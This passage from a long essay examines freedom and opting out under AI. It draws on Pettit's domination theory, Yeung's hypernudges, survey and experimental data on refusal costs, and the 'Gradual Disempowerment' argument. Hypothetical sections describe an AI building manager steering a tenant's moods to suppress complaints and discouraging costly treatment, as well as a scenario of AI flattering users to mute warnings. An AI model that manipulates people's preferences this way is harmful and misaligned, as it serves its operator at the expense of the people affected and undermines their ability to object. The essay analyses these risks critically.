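Yudkowsky also sees a danger that people who trust help completely may stop using their own strength, as some children with large trust funds do. His solution to both problems is to improve the rules of the world and then leave people to live under them. The rules should be stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. He compares them to gravity, which people work with instead of praying that it will ignore their aeroplanes.

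One reader commented that good rules might be so complicated that applying them would take intelligence, so people would again be governed by somebody's mind. Someone replied that judges also think in complicated ways, but we can predict them because we think in similar ways. That is less reassuring if the manager is much cleverer than its residents. Fixed rules can also be cruel. If Luis fell and broke his leg on a ledge, he would want the building to make an exception.

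### The kind master

Philip Pettit's objection to unchecked power applies even to a manager that gets all of this right. He told Yascha Mounk in *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free* that the Romans illustrated the idea with a slave whose master is so gentle and gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The slave does as he likes, but only because his master lets him. Prospect's *Just freedom* describes Pettit's more modern example, Nora in Henrik Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband denies her nothing, but he still has power over her.

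Pettit argued for this view in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), starting from a point made by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. If being free only meant being able to do what you want, a prisoner could free himself by learning to want what the warden allows. So freedom also requires having options you don't want. But if having those options were enough, you could free yourself by flattering whoever could take them away. Pettit finds that absurd, and concludes that you are free only if no one has the power to take them away.

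The point about flattery is less persuasive when the doorkeeper is a machine. If the building applies the same rules to all residents and nothing Luis says can change how it treats him, he has no reason to flatter it. But it could still refuse to let him in.

Suppose the building stops what it is doing whenever Luis tells it to. Whether this fully answers Pettit depends on why the building obeys. If it obeys only because it is kind, it is the gullible master again, and Luis is relying on that kindness to last. He is much better off if he can cut its power himself, or if a tenants' association or a court can make it stop.

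Pettit accepts some interference. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes his remark that an alcoholic may thank you for locking up the drinks cupboard. If the drinker can get the key back with a day's notice, you are carrying out his instructions and have little power over him. The same could be true of Luis and a building that wakes him at six because he told it to.

But Luis also has to consider the company that owns the building, which could change overnight how the AI responds to him. His stop command would then do only what the company allowed. Signing a lease that permits such changes wouldn't solve this because, as Pettit told Mounk, mutual agreement to a contract doesn't excuse a dominating power.

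Hamilton also discusses a counter-argument from Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think government by algorithm could reduce domination. They argue that an algorithm has no will, so it can't be anyone's master, and that it doesn't get hungry or proud as officials do. But they accept that an algorithm might transmit the will of its creators, which would be the main worry about Luis's landlord. It is less clear whether the AI itself could dominate him. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, says that a dominator must be aware of its power, and philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be aware of anything.

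Pettit asks whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and he allows that social norms can sometimes provide enough security without a law. Critics complain that this standard is impossible to meet, because enough of your neighbours could always band together against you, but Pettit doesn't demand complete protection. Those neighbours would also have to organise and agree on a plan, whereas Luis's landlord can already change his doors, his dinner and his work at any time.

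### Whose wish it is to stop

The stop command also protects Luis only if he sometimes wants to use it, and the building can influence whether he does. Karen Yeung's *'Hypernudge'* (2016) explains how such steering can work without removing any options. An ordinary nudge, such as a speed hump, is fixed and the same for everyone. Drivers can ignore Google Maps, but when they do, it works out new directions from where they are. Yeung calls a nudge that keeps adapting like this a hypernudge. The system adjusts the choices a person is offered as their behaviour changes, sends data back to its designers, and adjusts again based on what it learns from everyone else.

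Suppose the AI that manages Luis's building learns from experience how to keep complaints low. It may find that he gets restless on Sunday evenings, but that the feeling passes if an old friend calls. So it arranges for a friend to call. Luis enjoys the conversation and doesn't ask the AI to stop anything, then or in the next ten years. Nobody has lied to him or taken anything away, but we can infer little from his silence about whether he would want to live like this if he understood what the AI was doing.

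Yeung doubts that asking for consent in advance would help. She cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy a person encounters would take 244 hours a year. When Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to study their emotions, it said they had consented by accepting its terms of service, though they could hardly have expected the experiment. She also argues that agreeing to share data isn't agreeing to be deceived. The building could put up a sign in the lobby saying that it arranges residents' evenings to make them less likely to complain. That would be honest, but it might ruin the effect, since many nudges work best when people don't notice them.

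Yeung's argument rests on how these systems operate, and she doesn't measure how much they change people's behavior. Some effects may be small. Manipulative goodbyes from AI companions, for instance, delayed people by less than two minutes. But a building can influence Luis for years, and Pettit counts manipulating how someone understands an option as interference with the choice.

If Luis asks the building's AI to stop, it should normally do so, even if its earlier actions helped make him want this. Stopping by mistake usually does little harm, because he can ask it to start again, but ignoring a genuine request would leave him with no protection. If he doesn't ask, that is much weaker evidence of what he wants, because the AI may have caused his silence. The owner could learn more by keeping complaints out of the data the AI learns from, or by asking residents how they feel after a month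 living elsewhere.

An exception applies when the manager gains from being told to stop. Suppose Luis needs expensive physiotherapy after a fall, and the landlord pays for it. A manager trying to save money could schedule the sessions at six in the morning and keep mentioning how tired Luis looks until he asks to cancel them. Someone with no stake in the cost should talk to him before the treatment ends, and he should be able to resume it.

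Williamson's story contains an extreme case of machines shaping what people want. Near the end, the humanoids operate on the brain of their inventor, who has tried to stop them, and he wakes up pleased with them.

### In defence of the manager

A defender of the building could reply that something has always limited people's options. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* points out that laws, schools and markets make some choices easier and others harder. In Yeung's smaller example, someone who takes the last seat at a bar leaves you to stand or drink elsewhere, but hasn't wronged you.

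Pettit would answer that freedom means not depending on another's will, rather than not depending on anything. Luis can't get to his cliff whether a landslide or an AI manager blocks the path, but the landslide involves no one's will. He can learn where landslides happen and plan around them, whereas a manager can respond to his plans, and a new owner can give it new instructions.

The defender is still right that being steered is not bad in itself and that impersonal forces can do more damage than a kind manager. For example, a farmer who loses his family's land to market pressure may be worse off than anyone in Luis's building.

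A good manager can also widen people's options. Luis's neighbour, who uses a wheelchair, is singing in a choir across town for the first time in ten years because the building's AI manager now arranges her transport. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes assistance, which supports a person's choices because they matter to her own idea of a good life, from domination, which shapes her conduct to suit the helper's goals. By that definition, the manager is assisting her. Pettit would say that it still dominates her if the building's owner could cancel the transport at will. She shouldn't have to give up the choir, but the residents could ask for the right to replace the manager and keep the transport.

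Having more options is less useful to someone who has lost the habit of choosing. The Cosmos Institute worries that people could lose the practice that autonomy requires if technology decides for them, even while they keep the status of autonomous individuals. If Luis hasn't chosen even a sofa in ten years, the offer of a flat in any of fifty cities may only frighten him.

The strongest reply to Yudkowsky is that not everybody shares his admiration for living by one's own strength. A woman who has cleaned hospital wards for thirty years may want to sit in the garden while someone else deals with everything. If her manager made her struggle for the good of her character, it would overrule her much as the humanoids overrule Underhill. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI may resist what a person says she wants for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define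 flourishing. Such resistance seems hard to justify in her case. Amodei says that people don't need to be the best in the world at something to have a purpose, and can find one in stories and projects they love. If he is right, many people could live happily without the significance that Yudkowsky wants for them.

This is a good argument against making anyone struggle, but it doesn't answer Pettit, since people can be free of a master and still spend all day in the garden. It also doesn't justify locking up Luis's ropes just because his neighbours prefer a quiet life. A building where every floor is managed also imposes one ideal of life. The landlord could leave one floor unmanaged, but it would need its own caretaker and repairs, and if only three residents wanted to live there, the rent would be high.

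## The cost of staying out when most people use AI

The three tenants on an unmanaged floor would pay a high rent because so few people want to live there. Refusing AI in general may become more expensive in the same way, and many people in Britain already doubt they could do it. *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 UK adults, run from 12 to 15 June 2026. According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42% deliberately limited their AI use, but 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to.

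Both can be true because someone who stops using AI still meets it elsewhere, as Ana does at the letting agency. *Down with AI doom* (Devlin, 2026) quotes a respondent who saw "a vast difference between stopping using AI and stopping being exposed to AI".

The 70% figure measures what people expect, which may differ from what would happen if they tried to avoid AI completely. Most of them have probably never tried. "Exposed" could also mean as little as seeing an AI summary above search results and scrolling past it. And the figure doesn't measure how many people want to avoid AI. Still, the expectation matters, because people who think refusal is hopeless are unlikely to attempt it or to ask their bank for a human.

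Limiting AI use can also mean many things. A programmer who uses AI all day but never shows it her medical records could reasonably say she limits it. The most common reason people gave for limiting it was concern about privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for working the way they already do (22%), and neither reason amounts to rejecting AI. Gen Z, the youngest adults, were more likely than older groups both to use AI regularly and to limit it, perhaps because people who use AI a lot have more use to cut back.

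Some people use AI even though they wish it didn't exist. *The Imminent Burst*, an article in the King's student newspaper Roar News, quotes a respondent who doubted that anyone could get by without AI now and said, "although I use it every day I really wish it wasn't a thing".

### Switches, defaults and bosses

How hard it is to avoid AI depends partly on the product. Karandeep Singh (2026), in *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI*, lists several that leave the choice to the user. The search engine DuckDuckGo lets people turn its AI features off, the Firefox browser makes them opt-in, and the note-taking app Obsidian offers AI only through add-ons. Apple's AI features were off by default at launch, but Apple began turning them on automatically in January 2025. Users could still turn them off, but most won't if Barrett Caldwell is right about defaults.

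When Singh searches on Google, he has to scroll past a large block of AI-generated text to reach the website he was looking for. When another user wanted search without AI, Google pointed them to DuckDuckGo. In April 2025, WhatsApp told the BBC that its new AI button was entirely optional, though users couldn't remove it. Nobody had to press the button, but users had to keep ignoring it every day, which takes more effort than removing it once.

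Switching off an AI feature is also different from keeping your data out of AI training. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explains in its guide *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that many AI tools collect usage data by default. Someone who doesn't want AI in her word processor or her writing used to train it may have to find two settings.

Someone who wants to opt out may not find the settings to do it. In *Available but Not Usable* (2026), a study of teenagers and social media settings, one participant had deleted an Instagram account before but couldn't work out how to do it again without a hint. Participants found the same control more easily on TikTok, so the difficulty seems to come from Instagram's design.

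Singh predicts that companies will soon sell the absence of AI as a premium feature, much as YouTube sells the absence of adverts. This is plausible, but his examples, DuckDuckGo and Firefox, are free, so they don't yet show people paying extra. In a poll beside his article, 64% wanted fewer AI features, but only 104 people voted, and readers of an article about avoiding AI are hardly typical.

In one case, the version without AI was cheaper but hard to find. Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to the subscription that includes Word and Excel, and raised the price. In October 2025, Australia's consumer regulator sued, alleging that Microsoft told customers they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot only if they began to cancel. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

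Workers have less choice than customers when their employer wants them to use AI. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI well was now a basic expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Later that year, Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired some engineers who, without good reason, had missed his deadline to start using AI coding tools.

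These are technology companies, and most workplaces haven't gone as far. In King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a separate survey from April, 46% of British workers used AI for their jobs at least a few times a month, while more than a third rarely or never did. We can't tell how many of the 46% had been told to use it. But half of the employers surveyed said that if AI meant they needed fewer staff, they would see redundancies as a straightforward or even positive step. A worker who hears that may decide to use AI rather than be the only person in the office who refuses.

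### What real consent would take

The ethicist Odia Kane compares this situation with medical research in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* (2026), published by the research institute Data & Society. People who join a study should know its purpose, what will happen to them and their data, and what the risks are, and they can nearly always withdraw at any time.

Kane finds that the two usual ways of avoiding data collection fall short. One is to change the settings. A person can turn off location tracking in a social media app, but her taxi app still needs her location, and companies can combine data from several apps to fill the gaps. The other is to give up the technology altogether. Someone who gives up her smartphone protects her privacy but may lose touch with her community.

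Ethical researchers have to make sure that patients who leave a study still get their ordinary medical care, but nobody does the same for a woman who gives up her phone and may no longer hear about choir practice. Better information can't fix this. How much she loses by giving up her phone depends on what the rest of the choir does, and they may not realize they are making it harder for her.

### What students would pay for everyone to leave

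Economists have measured this kind of cost for social media. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments about TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using the app.

The researchers told students that they would later pick a sum of real money at random and offer it to anyone whose answers implied they would accept it. This gave students a reason to answer honestly, since a student who asked for $200 when she would have taken $50 might miss an offer of $100.

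They then asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate if all the other participants at their university were being asked to do the same. Finally, they asked about deactivating everybody's account, including the student's own. Students could ask to be paid for this or offer to pay for it. In an earlier version of the paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) explain that they promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university. Participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of this at about 45%, so they had some reason to take the question seriously.

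The averages below come from Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief on the experiment.

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | Need $55 | Need $47 |
| The student leaves, and the others are asked to leave too | Need $39 | Need $37 |
| All participants leave, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

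The first row is the usual measure of a product's worth, and by that measure both apps make students' lives much better. The last row suggests that the apps make their lives worse. The average user wanted $55 to give up TikTok on their own but would have paid $24 for the whole campus to be rid of it. Among students who didn't use the apps, 83% would have paid to switch off TikTok on campus and 56% to switch off Instagram.

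The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which people mostly use by themselves, to check whether students just disliked big technology companies or thought other people stared at their phones too much. Students valued map apps however the researchers asked the question, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them. Among Instagram users who wished the app didn't exist, 76% gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Among TikTok users who wished the same of TikTok, 40% gave that reason, and nearly a third said they stayed for entertainment.

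Participants disagreed more than the averages suggest. About 40% of TikTok users, and more than half of Instagram users, did not want the app switched off on campus. Although 60% of TikTok users would have welcomed four weeks without it, only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok, so many may have wanted just a temporary break. All the participants were students, whose social lives probably depend on these apps more than most people's do.

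### How everyone can end up joining

A simple example shows how people could end up using something that all of them wish didn't exist. Each person in a town decides whether to join a new service. Joining is worth 0 to her, and staying out is worth 20 − 50*s*, where *s* is the share of the town that has joined. Staying out is worth less as *s* rises because she misses more when more of her neighbours have joined.

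| Share who have joined | Joining pays | Staying out pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 |
| 20% | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | −10 |
| 100% | 0 | −30 |

Joining becomes better than staying out once more than 40% of people have joined. When everyone has joined, anyone who leaves alone lowers their payoff from 0 to −30, so nobody leaves, even though everyone would have a payoff of 20 if nobody had joined.

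If asked the researchers' questions, these townspeople would answer much like the students. Each would have to be paid at least 30 to leave alone, but would pay up to 20 for everyone to leave. They would give these answers even if none of them were addicted, misinformed or weak-willed.

If everyone in the town were the same, though, the service would never get started, because the first person to join would give up 20 and gain nothing. But people differ. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies to AI use the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that some people join after one other person has, while others wait for a crowd. Suppose 30% of the town love the service and join at once. If local employers then make another 11% use it, the share reaches 41%, and everyone else has a reason to follow.

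It's much harder to get back out. If half the town left together, the leavers would each get −5 and start to return. For the exit to last, more than 60% would have to leave at the same time. The 30% who love the service won't leave, so about six in seven of the others would have to.

A company that understands this can win customers by making life worse for people who stay out, without improving its product. Bursztyn and colleagues mention that the social network X stops people without an account from reading full threads, and that iPhones show messages from other phones in green bubbles, which some teenagers dread. The letting agency that puts Ana's application at the bottom of the pile affects her in much the same way, whether or not it means to.

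### Where AI is different

The main difference is that AI is useful to a person even if no one else uses it. Nobody would want to be the only person on Instagram, but a man who can't read a letter from his landlord can have AI translate it whether or not his neighbours use AI. We can account for this by adding a fixed benefit to joining and leaving the rest of the example unchanged.

| Benefit of using AI by itself | Staying out is better while the share is below | Each person's payoff if everyone joins | If nobody joins |
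|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0 | 20 |
| 15 | 10% | 15 | 20 |
| 30 | Never | 30 | 20 |

If the benefit is 15, people start joining earlier, so the trap is easier to fall into. It is also less harmful, because each person ends up only 5 worse off than if nobody had joined. If the benefit is 30, there is no trap, and the town is right to adopt AI. But anyone who refuses still ends up at −30, so a technology can be good for nearly everyone and still make life worse for the few who don't want it.

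The cost of opting out probably depends on what the AI is used for. Translating a letter with AI, like using a map app, hardly affects anyone else. Schoolwork and job applications are more competitive. If most applicants use AI to send out 200 applications each, the five that one woman writes carefully by hand may never reach a human reader.

The most direct evidence on AI concerns schoolwork. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues measured how much roughly 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading AI platform. Demand rose steeply with the share of other teenagers using AI. Parents may have feared that their own children would fall behind, though popularity might also have persuaded them that the product is good.

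We learn less from opinion surveys. In King's College London's April survey, 48% of people would rather avoid technologies based on AI, while 43% said they would use AI in the future. These figures don't show that many people feel forced to use AI, because they add up to only 91% and could describe entirely different people. The student newspaper's respondent who uses AI every day and wishes it didn't exist belongs to both groups, but we don't know how many others do. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons use it every week despite their concerns. Some of them may have no real choice, but many may simply find AI both useful and worrying.

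A better test would ask AI users the students' last question. Economists already estimate what AI is worth by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give it up for a month. Like the first row of the students' table, this doesn't show how people would value everyone stopping, because it assumes everyone else keeps using AI. Researchers could easily ask people in an office or a school year what they would pay, or want to be paid, for all of them to stop together.

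AI might also do collective harm unrelated to missing out. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which people use AI to save effort, their AI-written work becomes training data, and later AI systems get worse. People who get used to using AI for trivial tasks also start using it for important ones, which adds to the damage. The paper predicts that without intervention this will "assuredly and profoundly" reduce welfare. That seems far too confident, given how quickly AI systems have improved while AI-written text has spread across the internet.

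### Leaving together

If refusal fails because people refuse one at a time, they could try refusing as a group, without having to persuade the whole country. Ana and seven friends could agree to arrange their dinners by phone, so that deleting her assistant would no longer leave her out. Her bank is a much harder case, because she would need thousands of customers she has never met to join her.

Strangers can coordinate through a conditional promise. In the town, each person could sign up to leave only if more than 60% do, and nobody would have to move until enough people had signed. The researchers' promise to switch off the apps once they had recruited two thirds of a university worked in a similar way. Some of them have since founded Nomo, a company that works with retailers to encourage groups to spend time off social media together, so they have a stake in this remedy. They admit it's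 an open question whether many people will want it.

In the town, an agreement like this lasts without enforcement, because once everyone has left, anyone who rejoins gives up 20. But suppose Ana's grandson and his classmates all promise to write their own essays. The more of them keep the promise, the bigger the advantage for one who secretly uses AI, so the promise gets harder to keep. The class would need an enforced rule, such as writing the essays in a supervised room.

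Boycotts can be easier to organise, but they may not reduce people's dependence on AI. Euronews (2026) mentions a group called QuitGPT among the movements now forming against AI. Supporters who leave ChatGPT for a rival chatbot may well show OpenAI their disapproval, but switching wouldn't help someone who wanted less AI in her life. Devlin argues that the public can put financial pressure on brands by choosing where to spend its money, but people have less of that power when their employer buys the software.

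Unions can bargain over what employers require. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, American film and television writers won a contract that barred studios from requiring them to use AI. The contract does not protect a writer who refuses AI from having to compete with a colleague who chooses to use it and finishes a script in half the time.

Governments can change everyone's incentives at once. Bursztyn and colleagues consider a tax on social media use, which might drive away people who joined mainly out of fear and leave those who enjoy it. A general tax on AI would be harder to defend, since it would also fall on people who need AI to understand a letter from their landlord. The researchers doubt that broad bans on social media make sense for adults, because many users are glad to have it, and that objection is even stronger for AI.

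They see a stronger case for rules against features that mainly punish people for staying out. Applied to AI, such a rule might stop the letting agency from moving Ana down the list because she withheld her data. Laws requiring businesses to keep a human alternative go further, and some communities avoid the problem by refusing a technology together from the start. But a rule against penalties would still help Ana a good deal, and her neighbours could keep using as much AI as they liked.

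## Gradual disempowerment: when the economy and the state no longer need people

American film and television writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on AI because the studios needed writers to make new shows. If the studios had owned an AI system that wrote equally good scripts, they could have waited out the strike indefinitely.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work, taxes and military service. As AI supplies more of what people now provide, that need could fade without anyone intending it, and ordinary people could lose much of their influence. The paper calls this loss gradual disempowerment.

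### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly just by doing work that others need.
3. If AI does more of the work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
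4. These systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI will be better at collecting the rewards.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich from AI, for example, can lobby for laws that make it richer.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, humanity could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and might not survive.

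People influence the economy without trying, by working and spending money. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A woman can buy a coffee because somebody needs her work and pays her for it, and the café opens because customers like her have money.

| What people supply | How it gives them influence | What might replace it |
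|---|---|---|
| Work | Employers have to pay them, and they can strike | AI agents and robots |
| Taxes | Governments gain when citizens are educated and productive | Taxes on AI companies' profits |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders | Automated weapons and surveillance |
| Attention and conversation | Ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out with them | AI systems that write, spread and read most material |

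Soldiers have sometimes decided who governs by refusing orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. An automated force would refuse such an order only if its makers had designed it to.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would be enough to disempower people, even if no AI system sought power, because a firm that has a person check every decision will lose customers to a faster rival that doesn't. Using one social system to repair another, such as the state to repair the economy, may not help. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely on that income while the government no longer needed their taxes.

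"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two economic outcomes. In the milder one, people grow richer while their share of the economy and their say in it shrink. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

### What this does to people who refuse

Even the milder outcome could make opting out harder. Suppose a family that wants to live without AI earns £40,000 a year and rents a smallholding for £10,000 a year. Over some decades the economy grows tenfold, mostly through AI, and land rents grow with it, while the family's income only doubles. Their £80,000 buys more clothes and furniture than they could afford before, but the rent on the smallholding is now £100,000.

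Rents might not rise that fast. Data centres take up far less land than farms, and a government could reserve land for people who want to live differently. But the family would need political influence to get the government to do this, and they would have less influence too.

Leaving together worked when everyone in a town regretted joining a new service, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because a hundred families who left together would still have to pay the going price for their valley.

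People who refuse AI would probably lose bargaining power before anyone else. Sharma and colleagues expect workers to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. Someone who won't use an assistant may therefore be the first to lose her job, and with it the wages that paid for living without AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people may need AI to take part in some areas of culture, much as most people need a lawyer to deal with a court.

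*Gradual Empowerment?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2025), asks when humans were ever in control. It points out that an individual already has "near-zero bargaining power" against a society united against him. Each scriptwriter had just as little power alone, but about 11,500 of them shut down much of Hollywood by striking together. Gradual disempowerment threatens this collective power, which people who want to opt out need most.

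### How much work AI can already do

The easiest claim to test is that AI can replace people's work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 freelance projects, including animation, architecture and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork, and professionals had taken a median of 11.5 hours to complete them. An agent passed a project if at least two of three evaluators thought its work met the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

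| Date | Best agent | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from a Center for AI Safety update reported by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), and the November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Part of the rise by July came from a better set-up, in which a second AI agent played a demanding client and sent bad work back. The improvement is no less important for that, because an employer could use the same set-up.

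The 2026 paper *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. Progress could stall, but a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year gives little sign that it will.

But Mazeika and colleagues' index excludes physical labour, teamwork, any work that involves dealing with the client (such as tutoring), and projects whose results take time to appear. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean AI can do 41.3% of jobs. Even a freelance illustrator spends part of her week finding clients and working out what they want.

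People are also still needed to check the results. The Center for AI Safety found that AI judges overrated one recent model's work almost threefold. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

Workers can lose bargaining power long before AI replaces them. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers. Demand fell by about 7% for the kinds of work most exposed to AI after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings became less useful for predicting whom clients hired, while price became more useful. A freelancer with a ten-year reputation could still find work, but the reputation probably counted for less.

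Other freelancers are gaining. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Someone who refuses to use AI would have trouble taking most of those projects.

Rising wages would not show that workers were safe. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow as AI takes over more tasks and then collapse before it has taken them all. Wages rise at first because people are scarce for the tasks that only they can do, and fall later because too many people compete for the few such tasks that remain. If something like this happens, workers' bargaining power will peak and soon afterward disappear.

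### Whether institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In one of their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

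The Upwork figures fit this view, since chatbots reduced demand by only about 7% in more than three years, even in the most exposed work. But the data end in March 2026, before the agents made most of their gains on freelance projects.

Slow change would help people who want to opt out, because it leaves time to pass laws and set up alternatives. It is also consistent with the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, which is itself slow. They disagree with Kapoor and colleagues mainly about what institutions will do with the time. Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push the same institutions into replacing their own staff.

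In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. The comparison is reassuring because people found new work after both, but less so if AI can learn the new work too. Kulveit and colleagues think this ability makes AI different from earlier inventions.

Some reforms could also remove delays that protect people. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether drug testing could be faster, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They are probably right about both. But a bank also removes a bottleneck when it closes its counters, and that leaves Ana worse off.

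### Who would end up with the power

The AI researcher Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose out. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that if wages disappear, income will go to the people who own the companies, land and machines, and they could use AI to invest it well. He therefore expects power to end up with a small group of humans, unless AI systems have goals their developers didn't intend. He also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is more competent than people and shares their aims.

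Jan Kulveit answered in *Also very rough response* that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. He added that people might own things in name while having little say over them. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide how to spend the money. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power gradually and peacefully, since Charles I was beheaded. The objection is fair, but the King's position today still shows that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it.

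For someone who wants to opt out, this dispute matters less than it may seem. If AI systems do most of the work, Ana loses her bargaining power whether a thousand shareholders own those systems or nobody controls them.

Davidson also argues that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, with help from better AI. That is a good reason not to try to settle everything now. But people would need bargaining power to respond, and they would be losing it as the problem grew. Davidson himself sketched a scenario in which companies sell AI that flatters customers and plays down the danger, so warnings don't get through. He found it more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely.

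### Pensioners and oil states

Many people already live reasonably well although nobody needs their work. In July 2024, the British government announced that it would stop winter fuel payments to about ten million pensioners, but within a year it had restored the payments to most of them. The pensioners had votes and didn't need to threaten a strike. Many younger voters also had parents who wanted the money, or they expected to need it themselves one day.

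Pensioners are a minority, though, and workers pay for much of what they receive. If almost everyone lived on money from a few AI companies, the companies might have more influence than the voters. Greek governments repeatedly cut pensions after 2010, even though pensioners could vote, because the foreign lenders financing the state demanded that it spend less. A commenter replying on Kulveit's behalf in *Also very rough response* adds that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

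Oil states are a closer comparison for governments that don't need their citizens' taxes. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that such governments listen less to the public. Kuwait has a written constitution, gives its citizens free healthcare and employs most of those who work. Even so, its emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution in May 2024, and the government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship.

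Norway also grew rich from oil but remains a democracy. Its democracy was already well established when companies struck oil in 1969, which suggests that rights last better if people secure them before the money arrives. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so we can't tell from Norway whether those rights would survive if nobody needed their work.

### Paying people so that they can refuse

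Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest restricting AI ownership of assets, taxing AI revenue and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. But they expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the stronger their incentive to get around it.

The philosopher Karl Widerquist defends basic income because it gives people the power to say no. In *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), he considers someone who owns nothing. Other people own the land, and the law stops her growing food or building a shelter on it, so she has to work for somebody with property. An unconditional income large enough to live on would let her refuse. It could also let Ana turn down the letting agency that scores her and pay more to rent from a landlord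 who doesn't.

A basic income would let a worker survive without her job, so an employer who wanted her back would have to offer better terms. If AI could do her work, she could still live on the payment, but she would have less bargaining power because the employer would lose nothing if she refused. The payment would also need to keep up with the economy. A fixed £15,000 a year would rent less and less of the family's smallholding, so a fixed share of national income would be safer.

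A legislature could still cut a public dividend. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, and in 2016 the governor roughly halved the payment during a budget crisis. The state's supreme court upheld the cut.

Shares may be harder to take away than payments. Davidson suggests that governments give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns each year. The restriction on spending matters because people might otherwise sell off their investments. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and a few buyers grew very rich.

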